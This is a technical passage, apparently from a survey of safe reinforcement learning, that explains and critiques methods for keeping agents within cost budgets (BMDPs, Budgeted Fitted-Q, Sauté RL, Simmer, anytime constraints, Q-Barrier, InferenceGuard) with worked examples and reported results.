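Reweighting changes the policy smoothly as λ changes, whereas a policy that maximizes reward minus λ times cost can jump between actions. Suppose the original policy picks each of the robot's streets half the time. At λ = 0.5, the odds of taking the main road fall from 1 to about 0.22, and the expected cost falls from 2.5 to about 1.5. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, the expected predicted cost never rises with λ. Its derivative with respect to λ is minus the variance of the predicted cost across actions. Because the reweighting doesn't include reward, A-Lag shifts the imitated policy away from high-cost actions without maximizing reward at each λ.

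In all five simulated tasks, A-Lag had a lower average cost per episode than the same transformer without the adjustment, but its final reward was also lower in four. Kwon and colleagues do not claim that A-Lag meets the budget. The cost component predicts only the next step, so an action with a low immediate cost and a high later cost is not penalized, and the first test episode always runs without correction.

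## Allocating the budget action by action

A-Lag penalizes only the cost of the next step, so it can't reduce cost now to allow for a costly step later. In a budgeted Markov decision process (BMDP), the policy plans for this by taking the state s and a budget b, and choosing the budget for the next step along with each action. The budget starts at the user's threshold d. After that, b limits expected future cost and doesn't have to equal d minus the costs incurred so far.

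### Dividing a budget among possible futures

*Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) introduced BMDPs for online advertising, where an advertiser has a fixed sum to spend on many customers. The state is a customer's level of interest, and showing an ad costs money and may change that level. Earlier work fixed a budget for each customer and solved the resulting CMDP, which doesn't show what a larger or smaller budget would have earned. Boutilier and Lu compute the best value for every budget at once, for problems with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities.

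Let V_t(s,b) be the highest expected reward from state s with budget b and t steps left. For policies that don't randomize,

V_t(s,b) = max [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V_{t−1}(s′, b′(s′)) ],

where the maximum is over actions a and next budgets b′(s′), subject to

c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) b′(s′) ≤ b.

Each possible next state s′ has its own budget b′(s′). Only the average of these budgets, plus the cost of the action, has to fit within b.

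Suppose a visitor to the advertiser's site turns out to be a serious buyer half the time and a casual browser otherwise. An ad costs 1 and brings a net reward of 10 from a buyer or 1 from a browser. Each visit starts with a budget of 0.5, which limits expected spending. With no discounting, the best plan assigns a budget of 1 to buyers and 0 to browsers, for an expected spending of 0.5 and an expected reward of 5. A buyer therefore receives twice the budget that the visit started with. Assigning 0.5 in both cases would mean showing the ad to half of the buyers and half of the browsers, for an expected reward of only 2.75.

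Boutilier and Lu find these assignments with a greedy procedure. For each possible next state, they calculate the value per unit that each extra piece of budget adds, then allocate the pieces in descending order of that ratio. In the example, the ratios are 10 for buyers and 1 for browsers, so buyers receive budget first. The procedure is optimal because each state's value is concave in b when policies may randomize, for the same reason that the reward-cost frontier is concave.

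With a finite number of steps, the value is also piecewise linear in b, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Boutilier and Lu therefore merge neighboring pieces whose slopes are nearly equal. In a model with 15 states and 50 steps, the exact solution had an average of 3,066 pieces per state and took 1,055 seconds. Merging pieces in the first 45 rounds and calculating the last five exactly took 29 seconds, and the largest error was 0.21 on a value of about 59.

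At run time, the agent has to record the assigned budgets and use the one for the state it reaches. To test what happens if it doesn't, Boutilier and Lu simulated 1,000 customers who all start in the same state. They compared the BMDP policy with a variant that subtracts the actual cost from the previous budget at every step, and with another that pools all the unspent money after each step and redivides it among the customers.

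| Total budget | Assigned budgets | Subtracting actual costs | Pooling and dividing again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 8,210 | 4,106 | 8,579 |
| 2,000 | 10,905 | 4,429 | 11,019 |
| 5,000 | 15,692 | 5,270 | 15,658 |
| 10,000 | 18,110 | 6,329 | 17,942 |

Subtracting actual costs earned between a third and a half as much reward as using the assigned budgets. The comparison is a little unfair because the policy that subtracts actual costs planned for an expected-cost constraint but ran under a stricter one. A policy that planned for the stricter constraint from the start would do better.

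The higher value comes with a wide spread in spending. In one run with a budget of 10 per customer, the average spend was 10.01 but the standard deviation was 15.24. About 33% of customers exceeded the budget, and about 29% exceeded it by at least 50%. Even across 1,000 customers, total spending exceeded the global budget in 13 of 30 trials, once by 11.7%. Pooling kept the total within budget in all 100 trials, but it needs many customers running in parallel, so it doesn't work for a single robot.

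The assigned budgets help less when actions have less effect on outcomes. Boutilier and Lu also built a model with about 452,000 states from a large advertiser's records, in which customers behave quite randomly whatever ads they see. In that model, the assigned budgets earned 113,358 and subtraction earned 112,879.

### Making the next budget part of the action

Boutilier and Lu's procedure needs a list of the possible next states and their probabilities, which an agent driving in traffic doesn't have. Carrara, Leurent and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, extend BMDPs to continuous states and unknown dynamics. They put the budget into the state and the choice of the next budget into the action:

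- The augmented state is s̄ = (s,b).
- The augmented action is ā = (a,b′), an ordinary action together with a budget for the next step.
- The environment moves from s to s′ as usual, and the next augmented state is (s′,b′).

The budget therefore changes only when the policy changes it, and nothing subtracts the cost that the agent actually incurs. One of the reviewers for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, asked how a user could enforce a particular budget if the policy picks a new one at every step. The definition of optimality supplies the answer. Let V_r and V_c be a policy's expected future reward and cost from an augmented state. At every (s,b), an optimal policy has to do three things, in this order:

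1. Respect the budget, so that V_c(s,b) ≤ b.
2. Reach the highest V_r among the policies that respect the budget.
3. Reach the lowest V_c among those that tie on reward.

The limit applies to expected cost from each augmented state, so giving the next step a large budget raises the expected cost of the current choice, which must fit within the current budget. If the agent optimized cost first and reward second, it would always choose the lowest-cost behavior, and the budget would have no effect.

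### The Bellman equation and its inner problem

Let Q_r(s̄,ā) and Q_c(s̄,ā) be the expected future reward and cost after taking ā in s̄, and write Q for the pair (Q_r, Q_c) and R for the pair (r, c). Carrara and colleagues' Bellman equation is

Q*(s̄,ā) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Σ_ā′ π_greedy(ā′|s̄′; Q*) Q*(s̄′,ā′), with s̄′ = (s′,b′).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q, and the inner sum reduces to a maximum. With a budget, the greedy policy is the solution to a small constrained problem. Over all probability distributions ρ on augmented actions, it solves

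maximize E_ρ[Q_r(s̄′,ā′)] subject to E_ρ[Q_c(s̄′,ā′)] ≤ b′,

and if several distributions tie, it takes the one with the lowest expected Q_c. The agent has to solve this problem for every state and budget at which it evaluates the equation.

The right-hand side of the Bellman equation contains only s, a and b′, so the current budget b has no effect on Q. It matters only as the limit in the constraint when the agent chooses its next action.

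Unlike in Boutilier and Lu's formulation, the policy here picks b′ before it knows s′, so every possible next state gets the same budget. In the advertising example, the greedy policy must choose one b′ for both buyers and browsers. With b′ = 0.5 it earns 2.75, and randomizing over b′ doesn't help, although a reward of 5 is attainable within the same expected budget. This conflicts with Carrara and colleagues' statement that the greedy policy is optimal at every state and budget at once. The two formulations agree if each action has only one possible next state, but when outcomes are random, using a single b′ can reduce the reward.

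### Solving the inner problem with a convex hull

Carrara and colleagues solve the constrained problem geometrically. Each augmented action is a point with its Q_c on the horizontal axis and its Q_r on the vertical axis. Suppose the agent has five of them:

| Augmented action | Q_c | Q_r | What happens to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 2 | Stays |
| B | 4 | 8 | Stays |
| C | 6 | 8.5 | Falls below the line from B to D |
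| D | 10 | 11 | Stays, with the highest reward |
| E | 12 | 10 | Costs more than D and earns less |

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Discard dominated actions, meaning those that cost more than the cheapest action with the highest Q_r. This removes E.
2. Take the top frontier of the convex hull of the remaining points. This removes C, because a mix of B and D with an expected cost of 6 earns 9.
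3. Find the two neighboring points on the frontier whose costs q1 and q2 surround the budget, so that q1 ≤ b < q2.
4. Take the costlier action with probability p = (b − q1)/(q2 − q1), and the cheaper one otherwise.

For b = 7, the neighbors are B and D and p = (7 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.5, so the expected cost is 7 and the expected reward is 9.5. For b ≥ 10, the agent always takes D. The robot with three options on each trip needed the same kind of mix, which no fixed λ could produce but a budget determines directly.

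The last line of the published pseudocode selects the action with the highest Q_r if no pair of neighbors surrounds b. This is correct when b lies beyond the top of the frontier. But the line also applies when b is lower than the cost of every action, so it selects the highest-reward action when the budget is tightest. A reviewer questioned the line's comment that the budget is always respected.

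Carrara and colleagues consider only feasible budgets, those for which some policy has V_c(s,b) ≤ b, so in theory some action always fits the budget. In practice, a learned Q_c can be too high for every action, and a user can set a budget below the minimum attainable cost.

### Why convergence is not guaranteed

Value iteration, the standard way to solve a Bellman equation, starts from a guess for Q and repeatedly applies the equation's right-hand side. In ordinary reinforcement learning this always works, because the Bellman operator is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most x, they differ by at most γx after one application, so every guess converges to the same solution.

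Carrara and colleagues prove that the budgeted operator is not a contraction in any BMDP with at least two actions. It can multiply the difference between two value estimates by an arbitrarily large factor.

Suppose an agent with a budget of 1 can choose a safe action with cost 0 and reward 0 or a risky one with cost 1 and reward 100. It takes the risky action and gets a reward of 100. If a second estimate of the risky action's cost is 1.01, the action exceeds the budget, so the agent takes it with probability 1/1.01, for an expected reward of about 99. A difference of 0.01 in estimated cost therefore changes the reward by about 1. This factor of 100 is the slope of the reward-cost frontier between the two actions, which is also their Lagrange multiplier, and it has no upper limit.

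Without a contraction, value iteration might never settle. If it does settle, the result might be a different solution of the equation from Q*, because nothing guarantees that the equation has only one. Carrara and colleagues nevertheless saw convergence in all their experiments, and they suggested an explanation, that the operator is a contraction on sufficiently smooth Q-functions. Their submission presented this as a conjecture. A reviewer asked why, since the appendix proved it, and the published paper states it as a theorem. The condition is that for some L < 1/γ − 1, any two augmented actions in the same state satisfy

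|Q_r(s̄,ā₁) − Q_r(s̄,ā₂)| ≤ L |Q_c(s̄,ā₁) − Q_c(s̄,ā₂)|.

This condition severely limits the slope of the frontier. At γ = 0.9 an extra unit of cost may add at most 0.11 to the reward, and at γ = 0.99 at most 0.01. At γ = 1, which the paper uses in its dialogue experiment, no positive L meets the condition. For γ below 1, a designer can meet it by scaling down the rewards, since dividing all rewards by 100 also divides L by 100.

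But the condition appears to leave a gap, because it limits reward differences relative to cost differences and not the reverse. Suppose two actions both fit within the budget, with costs of 0 and 5 and nearly equal rewards. A tiny change in the estimate of Q_r can switch the greedy choice from one to the other, and the expected cost jumps by 5. Smaller reward units make such near-ties more common. So the theorem identifies steep frontiers as one source of instability but doesn't establish that the algorithm converges on a given task. Carrara and colleagues expect that it may diverge where the slope is high, and they recommend L2 regularization, a penalty on large network weights, to keep the learned Q smooth.

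### Budgeted Fitted-Q

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn Q from recorded transitions. Budgeted Fitted-Q (BFTQ) extends Fitted-Q, an older algorithm that turns value iteration into a series of regression problems. Each record holds the state, the action and the next budget b′, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state s′. One round of BFTQ works as follows:

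1. For each record, use the current network to predict Q_r and Q_c in state s′ for every action and every budget on a grid.
2. Run the convex-hull algorithm on those points with budget b′ to get the greedy mix.
3. Set the reward target to r plus γ times the expected Q_r of that mix, and the cost target to c plus γ times its expected Q_c.
4. Train the network to predict both targets, with a squared-error loss.

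The first round starts with Q equal to zero everywhere. Carrara and colleagues used 11 rounds for dialogue and 15 for driving.

One network takes the state and the budget b′ as input and predicts both Q_r and Q_c for each action. The state may be a long vector, whereas the budget is a single number that could easily have little effect on the output. Carrara and colleagues therefore pass the budget through a separate encoder, a small layer that expands it into a longer vector (of size 50 for dialogue and driving), before combining it with the state.

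BFTQ needs training data that covers both cautious and reckless behavior, so it draws a budget uniformly from the allowed range at the start of each episode. At each step, it either follows the current greedy policy or, with a probability that shrinks over time, draws a random augmented action from a distribution whose expected next budget is at most the current budget b. It retrains the greedy policy after every batch of episodes.

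Carrara and colleagues tested this exploration in a small maze with a safe corridor, which has low rewards and no cost, and a risky corridor, which has high rewards and high costs. For comparison, they collected data with an agent that explored only for reward. That agent went almost entirely down the risky corridor, and the BFTQ policy trained on its data did badly at low budgets. Drawing budgets uniformly produced data from both corridors, and the policy trained on that data did well across the whole range of budgets. The result is not surprising in such a small maze, but it shows that a budget-conditioned policy can't learn cautious behavior from data that has no examples of it.

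### The dialogue and driving experiments

Both larger experiments compare BFTQ with a baseline, FTQ(λ), which trains an ordinary Fitted-Q policy on r − λc for each of several fixed multipliers λ. They use ten FTQ(λ) runs for each BFTQ training run.

In the dialogue task, a system has ten turns to fill in a three-item form, such as the area, price range and food type for a restaurant booking. It can ask for an item by voice, with a 60% sentence error rate in the simulation, or ask the user to type it on a keypad. The keypad makes no recognition errors, but the user hangs up with probability 0.25. The system earns a reward for a correct form and incurs a cost for a hang-up, so the budget is the highest hang-up probability the operator accepts.

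On the project's website, Carrara and colleagues show the same policy at two budgets. With a budget of 0, it never uses the keypad. It keeps asking again for the item that the speech recognizer is least sure of, until the ten turns run out and the dialogue fails. With a budget of 0.5, it starts by voice and switches to the keypad for one doubtful item. It uses the keypad twice more after the user rejects its summaries, and the user then hangs up. If each keypad request has a hang-up probability of 0.25, the chance of a hang-up over three requests is 58%. One dialogue can exceed the budget because other dialogues need the keypad less.

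In the driving task, a car on a two-lane road chooses among five maneuvers: keep going, change to the left lane, change to the right lane, speed up or slow down. There are slow vehicles ahead and others approaching in the opposite lane. The reward is proportional to speed, and the cost is 1/H for each step in the opposite lane, where H is the episode length. A budget of 0.2 allows the car to spend about a fifth of the episode in the opposite lane. The cost doesn't measure collisions, so meeting the budget limits exposure to danger but doesn't guarantee safety.

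Carrara and colleagues plotted reward against cost for BFTQ and FTQ(λ), with six random seeds for dialogue and ten for driving. BFTQ did almost as well as FTQ(λ) on both tasks and varied less between seeds. It also gave better control of expected cost, since the user of FTQ(λ) has to run each policy to find its cost.

BFTQ stayed within every budget in the dialogue task but not in the driving task. At a budget of 0, its average cost in the driving task was about 0.1, so the car spent at least a tenth of the episode in the opposite lane instead of none of it. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to a Q_c that is too low, which may result from approximating Q with a neural network or from training on sampled next states instead of exact expectations. BFTQ doesn't subtract actual costs from the budget, so nothing corrects such an error at run time, and the agent exceeds the budget by the same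 amount on average however long it operates.

Replacing ten training runs with one cuts computation by less than a factor of ten, because BFTQ builds a convex hull for every record in every round. In the driving task, each hull starts from 505 points, one for each combination of five maneuvers and 101 budgets. Carrara and colleagues call building the hulls the main bottleneck and spread the work over many processors.

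The hull also requires a finite list of actions. This works for a choice among five maneuvers, but the robots in most safe reinforcement learning benchmarks choose continuous joint forces, so BFTQ can't run on them without further approximation.

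## Tracking the budget that remains during an episode

The designer can subtract each cost from the budget as it occurs, instead of letting the policy choose its next budget as in BFTQ. Sootla and colleagues do this in Sauté RL (from "safety augmented"). The user's threshold d becomes the starting budget, and the aim is to keep every episode's total cost at or below d.

Sauté RL leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes the environment. A wrapper around the simulator does the following:

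1. At the start of an episode, it sets b_0 = d and adds the budget to the state that the policy receives.
2. After each step, it updates the budget to b_{t+1} = (b_t − c_t)/γ.
3. On any step where b_t is below zero, it replaces the reward with −n, where n is a penalty that the designer chooses.

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the wrapped environment. Neural networks learn more easily from small inputs, so the wrapper supplies the normalized budget x = b/d, which starts at 1 and follows x_{t+1} = (x_t − c_t/d)/γ.

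The table traces an episode with d = 3, γ = 0.9, an ordinary reward of 1 per step and n = 10.

| Step | Budget b | Normalized budget x | Cost | Reward in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 0.74 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 0.54 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.33 | −0.11 | 0 | −10 |
| 6 | −0.37 | −0.12 | 0 | −10 |

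The discounted total is 1 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 3.20, which is 0.20 over the threshold. The budget rises between steps 1 and 2 because later costs count for less. The agent still receives the normal reward at step 4 because the formula uses the budget at the start of the step. After that, the penalty applies until the episode ends, since costs are never negative and so the budget can't rise back above zero.

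Dividing by γ can make x very large in long episodes. If the agent incurs no cost, x grows by a factor of 1/γ per step, and at γ = 0.99 it reaches about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. Sootla and colleagues set the cost discount to 1 in all their Sauté RL experiments. This keeps x between 0 and 1 until the agent overspends and makes d a limit on the undiscounted total cost.

### Why a standard algorithm is enough

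The next budget and the reward depend only on the current state, the current budget and the action. The wrapped problem is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process with no constraint. Sootla and colleagues prove that, for any finite n and under mild continuity conditions, its optimal value satisfies the usual Bellman equation

V(s,b) = max over a of [ r_n(s,b,a) + γ E V(s′,b′) ],

where r_n is the modified reward and γ discounts reward. Some optimal policy depends only on s and b. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, this operator is a contraction, so value iteration avoids the convergence problem of BFTQ. The agent also doesn't have to build a convex hull for every state, and its actions can be continuous.

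The penalty makes this a per-episode constraint. If the penalty n is infinite, a policy with any chance of exceeding the budget d has an expected reward of minus infinity, so any policy with a finite expected reward stays within d with probability one. The best of these policies also solves the original problem under a per-episode constraint, provided that some policy can meet the constraint. In practice, agents train with a finite n. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows, but they acknowledge that a policy for a large n may be a poor approximation in some settings.

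The robot with three options on each trip shows the benefit of tracking the remaining budget. With four trips and a total threshold of 10, or 2.5 per trip, it can take the main road twice and then the side street twice, which lowers its budget from 10 to 6, 2, 1 and 0. Its reward is 32, or 8 per trip, the most that any policy can earn at an average cost of 2.5. When the robot updated λ instead, it went over budget on its first nine trips.

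### The reward given up

With a threshold of 9, the same robot can take the main road only once, for a total reward of 28. Under an expected-cost constraint, it could take the main road twice in two thirds of its episodes and once in the rest, earning 30.67 on average, but its cost would exceed 9 whenever it took the main road twice.

Sootla and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulation by applying Sauté RL to TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and comparing it with Lagrangian methods and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). In one task, a robot arm reaches for a target near an unsafe region, with d = 10. In the other, a small robot called Point must go around a hazard to reach its goal, with d = 20. The three cost figures are the mean, the 90th percentile and the 99th percentile.

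| Method | Arm: reward | Arm: cost | Point: reward | Point: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO, no constraint | −60.85 | 18.2, 19.1, 19.4 | 2.89 | 16.2, 52, 55 |
| Sauté TRPO | −61.35 | 4.5, 8.8, 9.1 | 2.77 | 0.2, 0, 0 |
| CPO | −60.88 | 10.0, 11.7, 13.2 | 2.93 | 17.9, 52, 58 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | −61.15 | 6.4, 12.4, 14.9 | 2.96 | 19.2, 52, 55 |
| PID Lagrangian | −61.17 | 5.7, 10.0, 10.9 | 2.90 | 18.2, 52, 60 |

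On the Point task, every method with an expected-cost constraint kept its mean cost below 20, but at least one episode in ten had a cost of 52 or more. Sauté TRPO earned 6% less than Lagrangian TRPO, a small difference compared with the spread between episodes. The comparison somewhat favors Sauté TRPO because Sootla and colleagues set the threshold near the unconstrained agent's average cost, which left the expected-cost methods almost nothing to correct.

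Sauté TRPO also left about 99% of its budget unused on this task. The 99th percentile of its episode cost is zero, so if the figures describe one pool of episodes, at most 1% of episodes had any cost. Those episodes would need an average cost of at least 19, close to the threshold, to produce the overall mean of 0.19. The box plots of the trained policies show a few violations on the Point and Car tasks.

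On a simpler task, swinging up a pendulum, the Sauté versions of three algorithms stayed within the threshold of d = 30 in every plotted episode. Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability one, but they tested each algorithm on five seeds with 100 episodes each. If those episodes were independent, an algorithm with a true violation rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of no violations in 500 episodes.

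### Changing the threshold after training

A user can change the threshold without retraining because it is only the starting value of b. To test this, Sootla and colleagues trained separate policies at thresholds of 40, 60 and 80, then ran the policy trained at 60 with thresholds of 40 and 80. It performed about as well as the policies trained for those thresholds, but some episodes exceeded the limit. They then trained new policies with a starting budget drawn uniformly between 5 and 100 for each episode, and these stayed within the limit more reliably than the policy trained only at 60. They report these results only as box plots over five seeds, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

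If the wrapper normalizes the remaining budget by dividing it by each episode's own threshold, every episode starts at x = 1, and the policy can't distinguish a threshold of 5 from one of 100. Dividing by a fixed number, such as the highest training threshold, solves this. If that number is 100, an episode with a threshold of 40 starts at x = 0.4.

A second difficulty is that few training episodes start with a low budget. With uniform sampling between 5 and 100, only about one episode in nineteen starts below 10. The agent also sees low budgets late in other episodes, after it has used most of a larger one, but a car near its destination with 5 units left may need little caution, whereas a car that sets out with 5 has to plan its whole route around them. A policy trained only at 60 and then run at 80 starts with a budget above any value it met in training. Sampling strict thresholds more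 often would be an easy remedy for the shortage of low starting budgets, though Sootla and colleagues don't test it.

### What the penalty can't do

Sootla and colleagues measured the effect of n on a double pendulum, where the agent balances two linked poles. The cost peaks at 1 when the first pole leans 25 degrees to one side, and is 0.5 per step when that pole is held exactly upright. The threshold was 40.

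| Penalty n | Mean reward | Mean cost | 95th percentile of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

Even with n = 0, which only stops the reward once the budget runs out, the 95th percentile stayed below 40. Changing n affected rarer episodes. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers, but values of 10,000 and above added some. Sootla and colleagues attribute the added outliers to numerical problems, since the ordinary reward per step is at most about 1. So n has a useful range, and the theoretical advice to make it as large as possible fails in practice.

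Without the penalty, the agent behaved much like one with no constraint. When the penalty remained but the policy did not receive the budget as input, the double-pendulum agent became too cautious and left much of its budget unused. Hiding the budget did little harm in the swing-up task, where all episodes start in nearly the same position and so have similar budgets at each step.

If the penalty is finite, the agent will still exceed the budget when the gain is large enough. The formula sets the penalty at n for every step that remains, so it shrinks as the episode nears its end. Suppose n = 200 and a risky action gains 1 unit of reward but has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the budget. The expected penalty is about 20 with 100 steps left, so the agent avoids the action, but it is only 0.2 with one step left, so the agent takes the risk.

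After the budget runs out, every action earns a reward of −n, so the agent has no reason to avoid further costs. If a task ends when the robot falls over, the agent can benefit from falling because that stops the penalties. The penalty also does not prevent violations during training, which Sootla and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Raising the budget during training

In a follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) adjust the starting budget to reduce those training violations. Their method, Simmer, begins with a strict budget and raises it toward the target as training proceeds. They had noticed that strict budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost early in training.

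PI Simmer and Q Simmer adjust the budget after each round of training. PI Simmer follows a planned schedule and corrects it in proportion to the current gap between the reference budget and the observed result, and to the accumulated past gaps. Q Simmer learns whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. Its reward is 2 for lowering the budget when costs are well above it or raising it when they are well below, and −1 for a move in the wrong direction.

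On the pendulum, both versions had fewer violating episodes than Sauté RL with PPO, another standard policy-gradient algorithm. PI Simmer was the better of the two, but the designer has to supply a sensible schedule. Neither version removed the burst of violations at the start, which Sootla and colleagues consider unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment.

Sootla and colleagues also added the tracked budget to Lagrangian methods with an expected-cost constraint. On the pendulum, Lagrangian PPO had trouble converging without the budget and almost never exceeded the average limit with it. In theory, a policy doesn't need the budget under a discounted expected-cost constraint, so the improvement probably comes from easier learning. They suggest that when costs are rare, an agent without the budget finds out about a violation only after the episode, while an agent with it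 can tell at every step how close it is to the limit.

On larger robot tasks, Simmer raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 during training. Its reward was about the same as that of a PID Lagrangian method without a schedule, and its cost was generally lower. Simmer needs more training data because the agent effectively learns a series of policies. It isn't a substitute for sampling thresholds at random if the aim is an adjustable policy. It trains on the strict budgets first, and PPO discards old data, so the final network may have lost the behavior it learned at low thresholds.

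### The computational cost of exact tracking

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies constraints that require the accumulated cost to stay at or below d at every step with probability one. If costs are never negative, this is the same as a per-episode constraint. If some costs are negative, it is stricter. For example, refueling a car counts as a negative fuel cost, so the total for a trip may be within the budget even though the tank ran dry halfway.

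A policy without access to past costs can do arbitrarily worse than one that tracks them, even with one state, two actions and two steps. For example, suppose the total cost must never exceed a budget of d = 1, and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the second step, the agent can incur a cost of 1 for a reward of 100 or do nothing. A policy that tracks its cost can collect the reward half the time, while one that doesn't must always do nothing. Raising the reward widens this gap without limit.

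Unlike an expected-cost constraint, an anytime constraint never requires a randomized policy. But finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. McMahan and Zhu show this with the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. With two constraints, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard.

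One exact method starts from the initial state with an accumulated cost of 0 and lists every pair of state and accumulated cost that the agent can reach. It follows only actions that cannot push the accumulated cost above the budget d at that step. It then solves an ordinary unconstrained problem over these pairs, with no penalty, because the unsafe actions are no longer available. An action that stays within the budget at one step can still lead to a dead end, where every action could exceed d. If no policy avoids the dead ends, the method reports that the problem is infeasible.

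The exact method's time and memory grow in proportion to the number of distinct cost totals the agent can have at any one step. If the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, a threshold of 25 allows only 26 totals, from 0 to 25. If costs are arbitrary decimals, twenty decisions to take or leave an item can produce up to about a million totals. On knapsack problems with costs drawn between 0 and 1, the exact method took about a minute for only 15 steps.

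McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of a small unit. Over H steps, the error is at most H units, so the designer can limit how far the true cost may exceed the threshold d by choosing the unit. Problems with 100 steps took about 2 seconds with an allowed excess of 10%, and less than a thousandth of a second with an allowed excess of 100%. A designer who can't accept any excess can run the method with a smaller threshold, but the reward may then drop sharply.

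The reward is a discontinuous function of the threshold. The robot with four trips earns 32 at d = 10 but only 28 at d = 9.99, because the second trip on the main road no longer fits. A neural network that takes b as input does not need a list of the totals, but it tends to smooth out such jumps. A policy that acts the same at 9.99 as at 10 takes the main road twice and exceeds the limit. The reward-cost frontier for expected cost has no such jumps above the minimum attainable cost, so small errors in b matter less there.

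### Filtering actions at run time

McMahan and Zhu's method removes unsafe actions in advance, which requires knowing all possible costs. A learned cost critic allows a similar check while the agent operates. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to SCARED, which adapts to new tasks by reading its own history, as the transformer behind A-Lag does. SCARED already takes the remaining budget into account, but on its own it can still choose an action whose predicted cost exceeds that budget.

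Their filter, Q-Barrier, takes the highest prediction from several cost critics, so that it is less likely to underestimate the future cost Q_c(s,a). For a finite set of actions, it then makes the probability of each action proportional to

π(a|s) exp(−max(0, Q_c(s,a) − b)).

With b = 3, an action with a predicted cost of 2 keeps its full weight, and one with a predicted cost of 5 keeps about 14%. When the budget is ample, the filter changes nothing. For continuous actions, the filter samples eight candidates from the policy and reweights them. Unlike A-Lag, Q-Barrier accounts for all future cost and responds within the episode.

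The budget resets to d at the start of each test episode, but the formal constraint limits the average expected cost over all test episodes, so a single episode may exceed d. Kwon and colleagues compared the filter with unmodified SCARED on 100 test tasks in each of five environments. In a dark room with hidden obstacles, the average return per episode rose from 0.62 to 0.90 and the cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87. For a four-legged robot with a target speed, the return rose from 248 to 324 and the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34. For a two-legged running robot, the cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return also fell, from 253 to 154. That environment had the largest errors in predicting the network's internal state, which may have made the filter too cautious.

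In two navigation tasks, the filter had a higher cost than SCARED in the first episodes, before there was enough history for good predictions. Its cost fell below SCARED's in the second or third episode. When Kwon and colleagues varied d, the filter had the highest total return in four of the five environments and met the average limit at most thresholds. The violations occurred near d = 0, where even a small error in the critic is enough to exceed the budget.

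Kwon and colleagues prove that the margin between budget and predicted cost shrinks by at most the critic's error plus a term for the prediction error at each step. The filter can still choose an action with a negative margin, so this bound doesn't guarantee safety. They also tried a strict version that removes such actions and, if none remain, takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. It gave similar results in most environments.

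A stronger guarantee is possible if the designer already has a safe policy. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) tracks the cost during each training episode and uses a pessimistic estimate of the safe policy's future cost to decide when to switch to that policy. The safety constraint holds in every episode of training, with a probability that the designer sets. The agent learns its new policy in a model of the environment, where any action that would trigger the switch ends the simulated episode.

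### Tracking a budget while generating text

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the Sauté construction to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). A separate cost model scores the partial response for harmfulness, and the budget falls according to the same update rule as in Sauté RL.

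InferenceGuard trains a small critic on a language model's internal activations, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The critic predicts whether any budget will remain at the end and how good the finished response will be. At run time, InferenceGuard samples several continuations, scores them and extends the best ones. A continuation's score is its predicted quality if the critic predicts that some budget will remain, and a large penalty otherwise.

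The prediction is essential. Ji and colleagues added the tracked budget to two methods that choose one token at a time, and it didn't help. The budget had no effect on the choice of token until it ran out, and after that the response couldn't recover.

On a public set of safety-related prompts with a threshold of 10, InferenceGuard kept every response from Beaver-7B-v3, a model that had already had safety training, within the budget. With Alpaca-7B, which had not had safety training, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget, so about one in eleven exceeded a limit that, according to the paper's title, holds almost surely. The theorem covers an optimal policy for the infinite-penalty problem, whereas InferenceGuard searches a limited number of samples with a learned critic. Staying within the budget also means only that the cost model gave the response a low enough score, so a harmful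 response can stay within the budget if the cost model misjudges it.

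## Training one policy online for many thresholds

A designer who needs only an expected-cost constraint can append the user's threshold d to the state. This is simpler than tracking a remaining budget, which changes at every step, because d stays constant for the whole episode. The policy becomes π(a|s,d), and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged. Yao and colleagues built two such baselines from Lagrangian versions of SAC and DDPG, two standard algorithms that learn from stored experience. Both baselines collected their training episodes at d = 20, 40 and 60. At thirteen test thresholds from 10 to 70, the SAC version exceeded the limit by an average of 5 to 13 units, depending on the task.

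### Why appending the threshold works poorly

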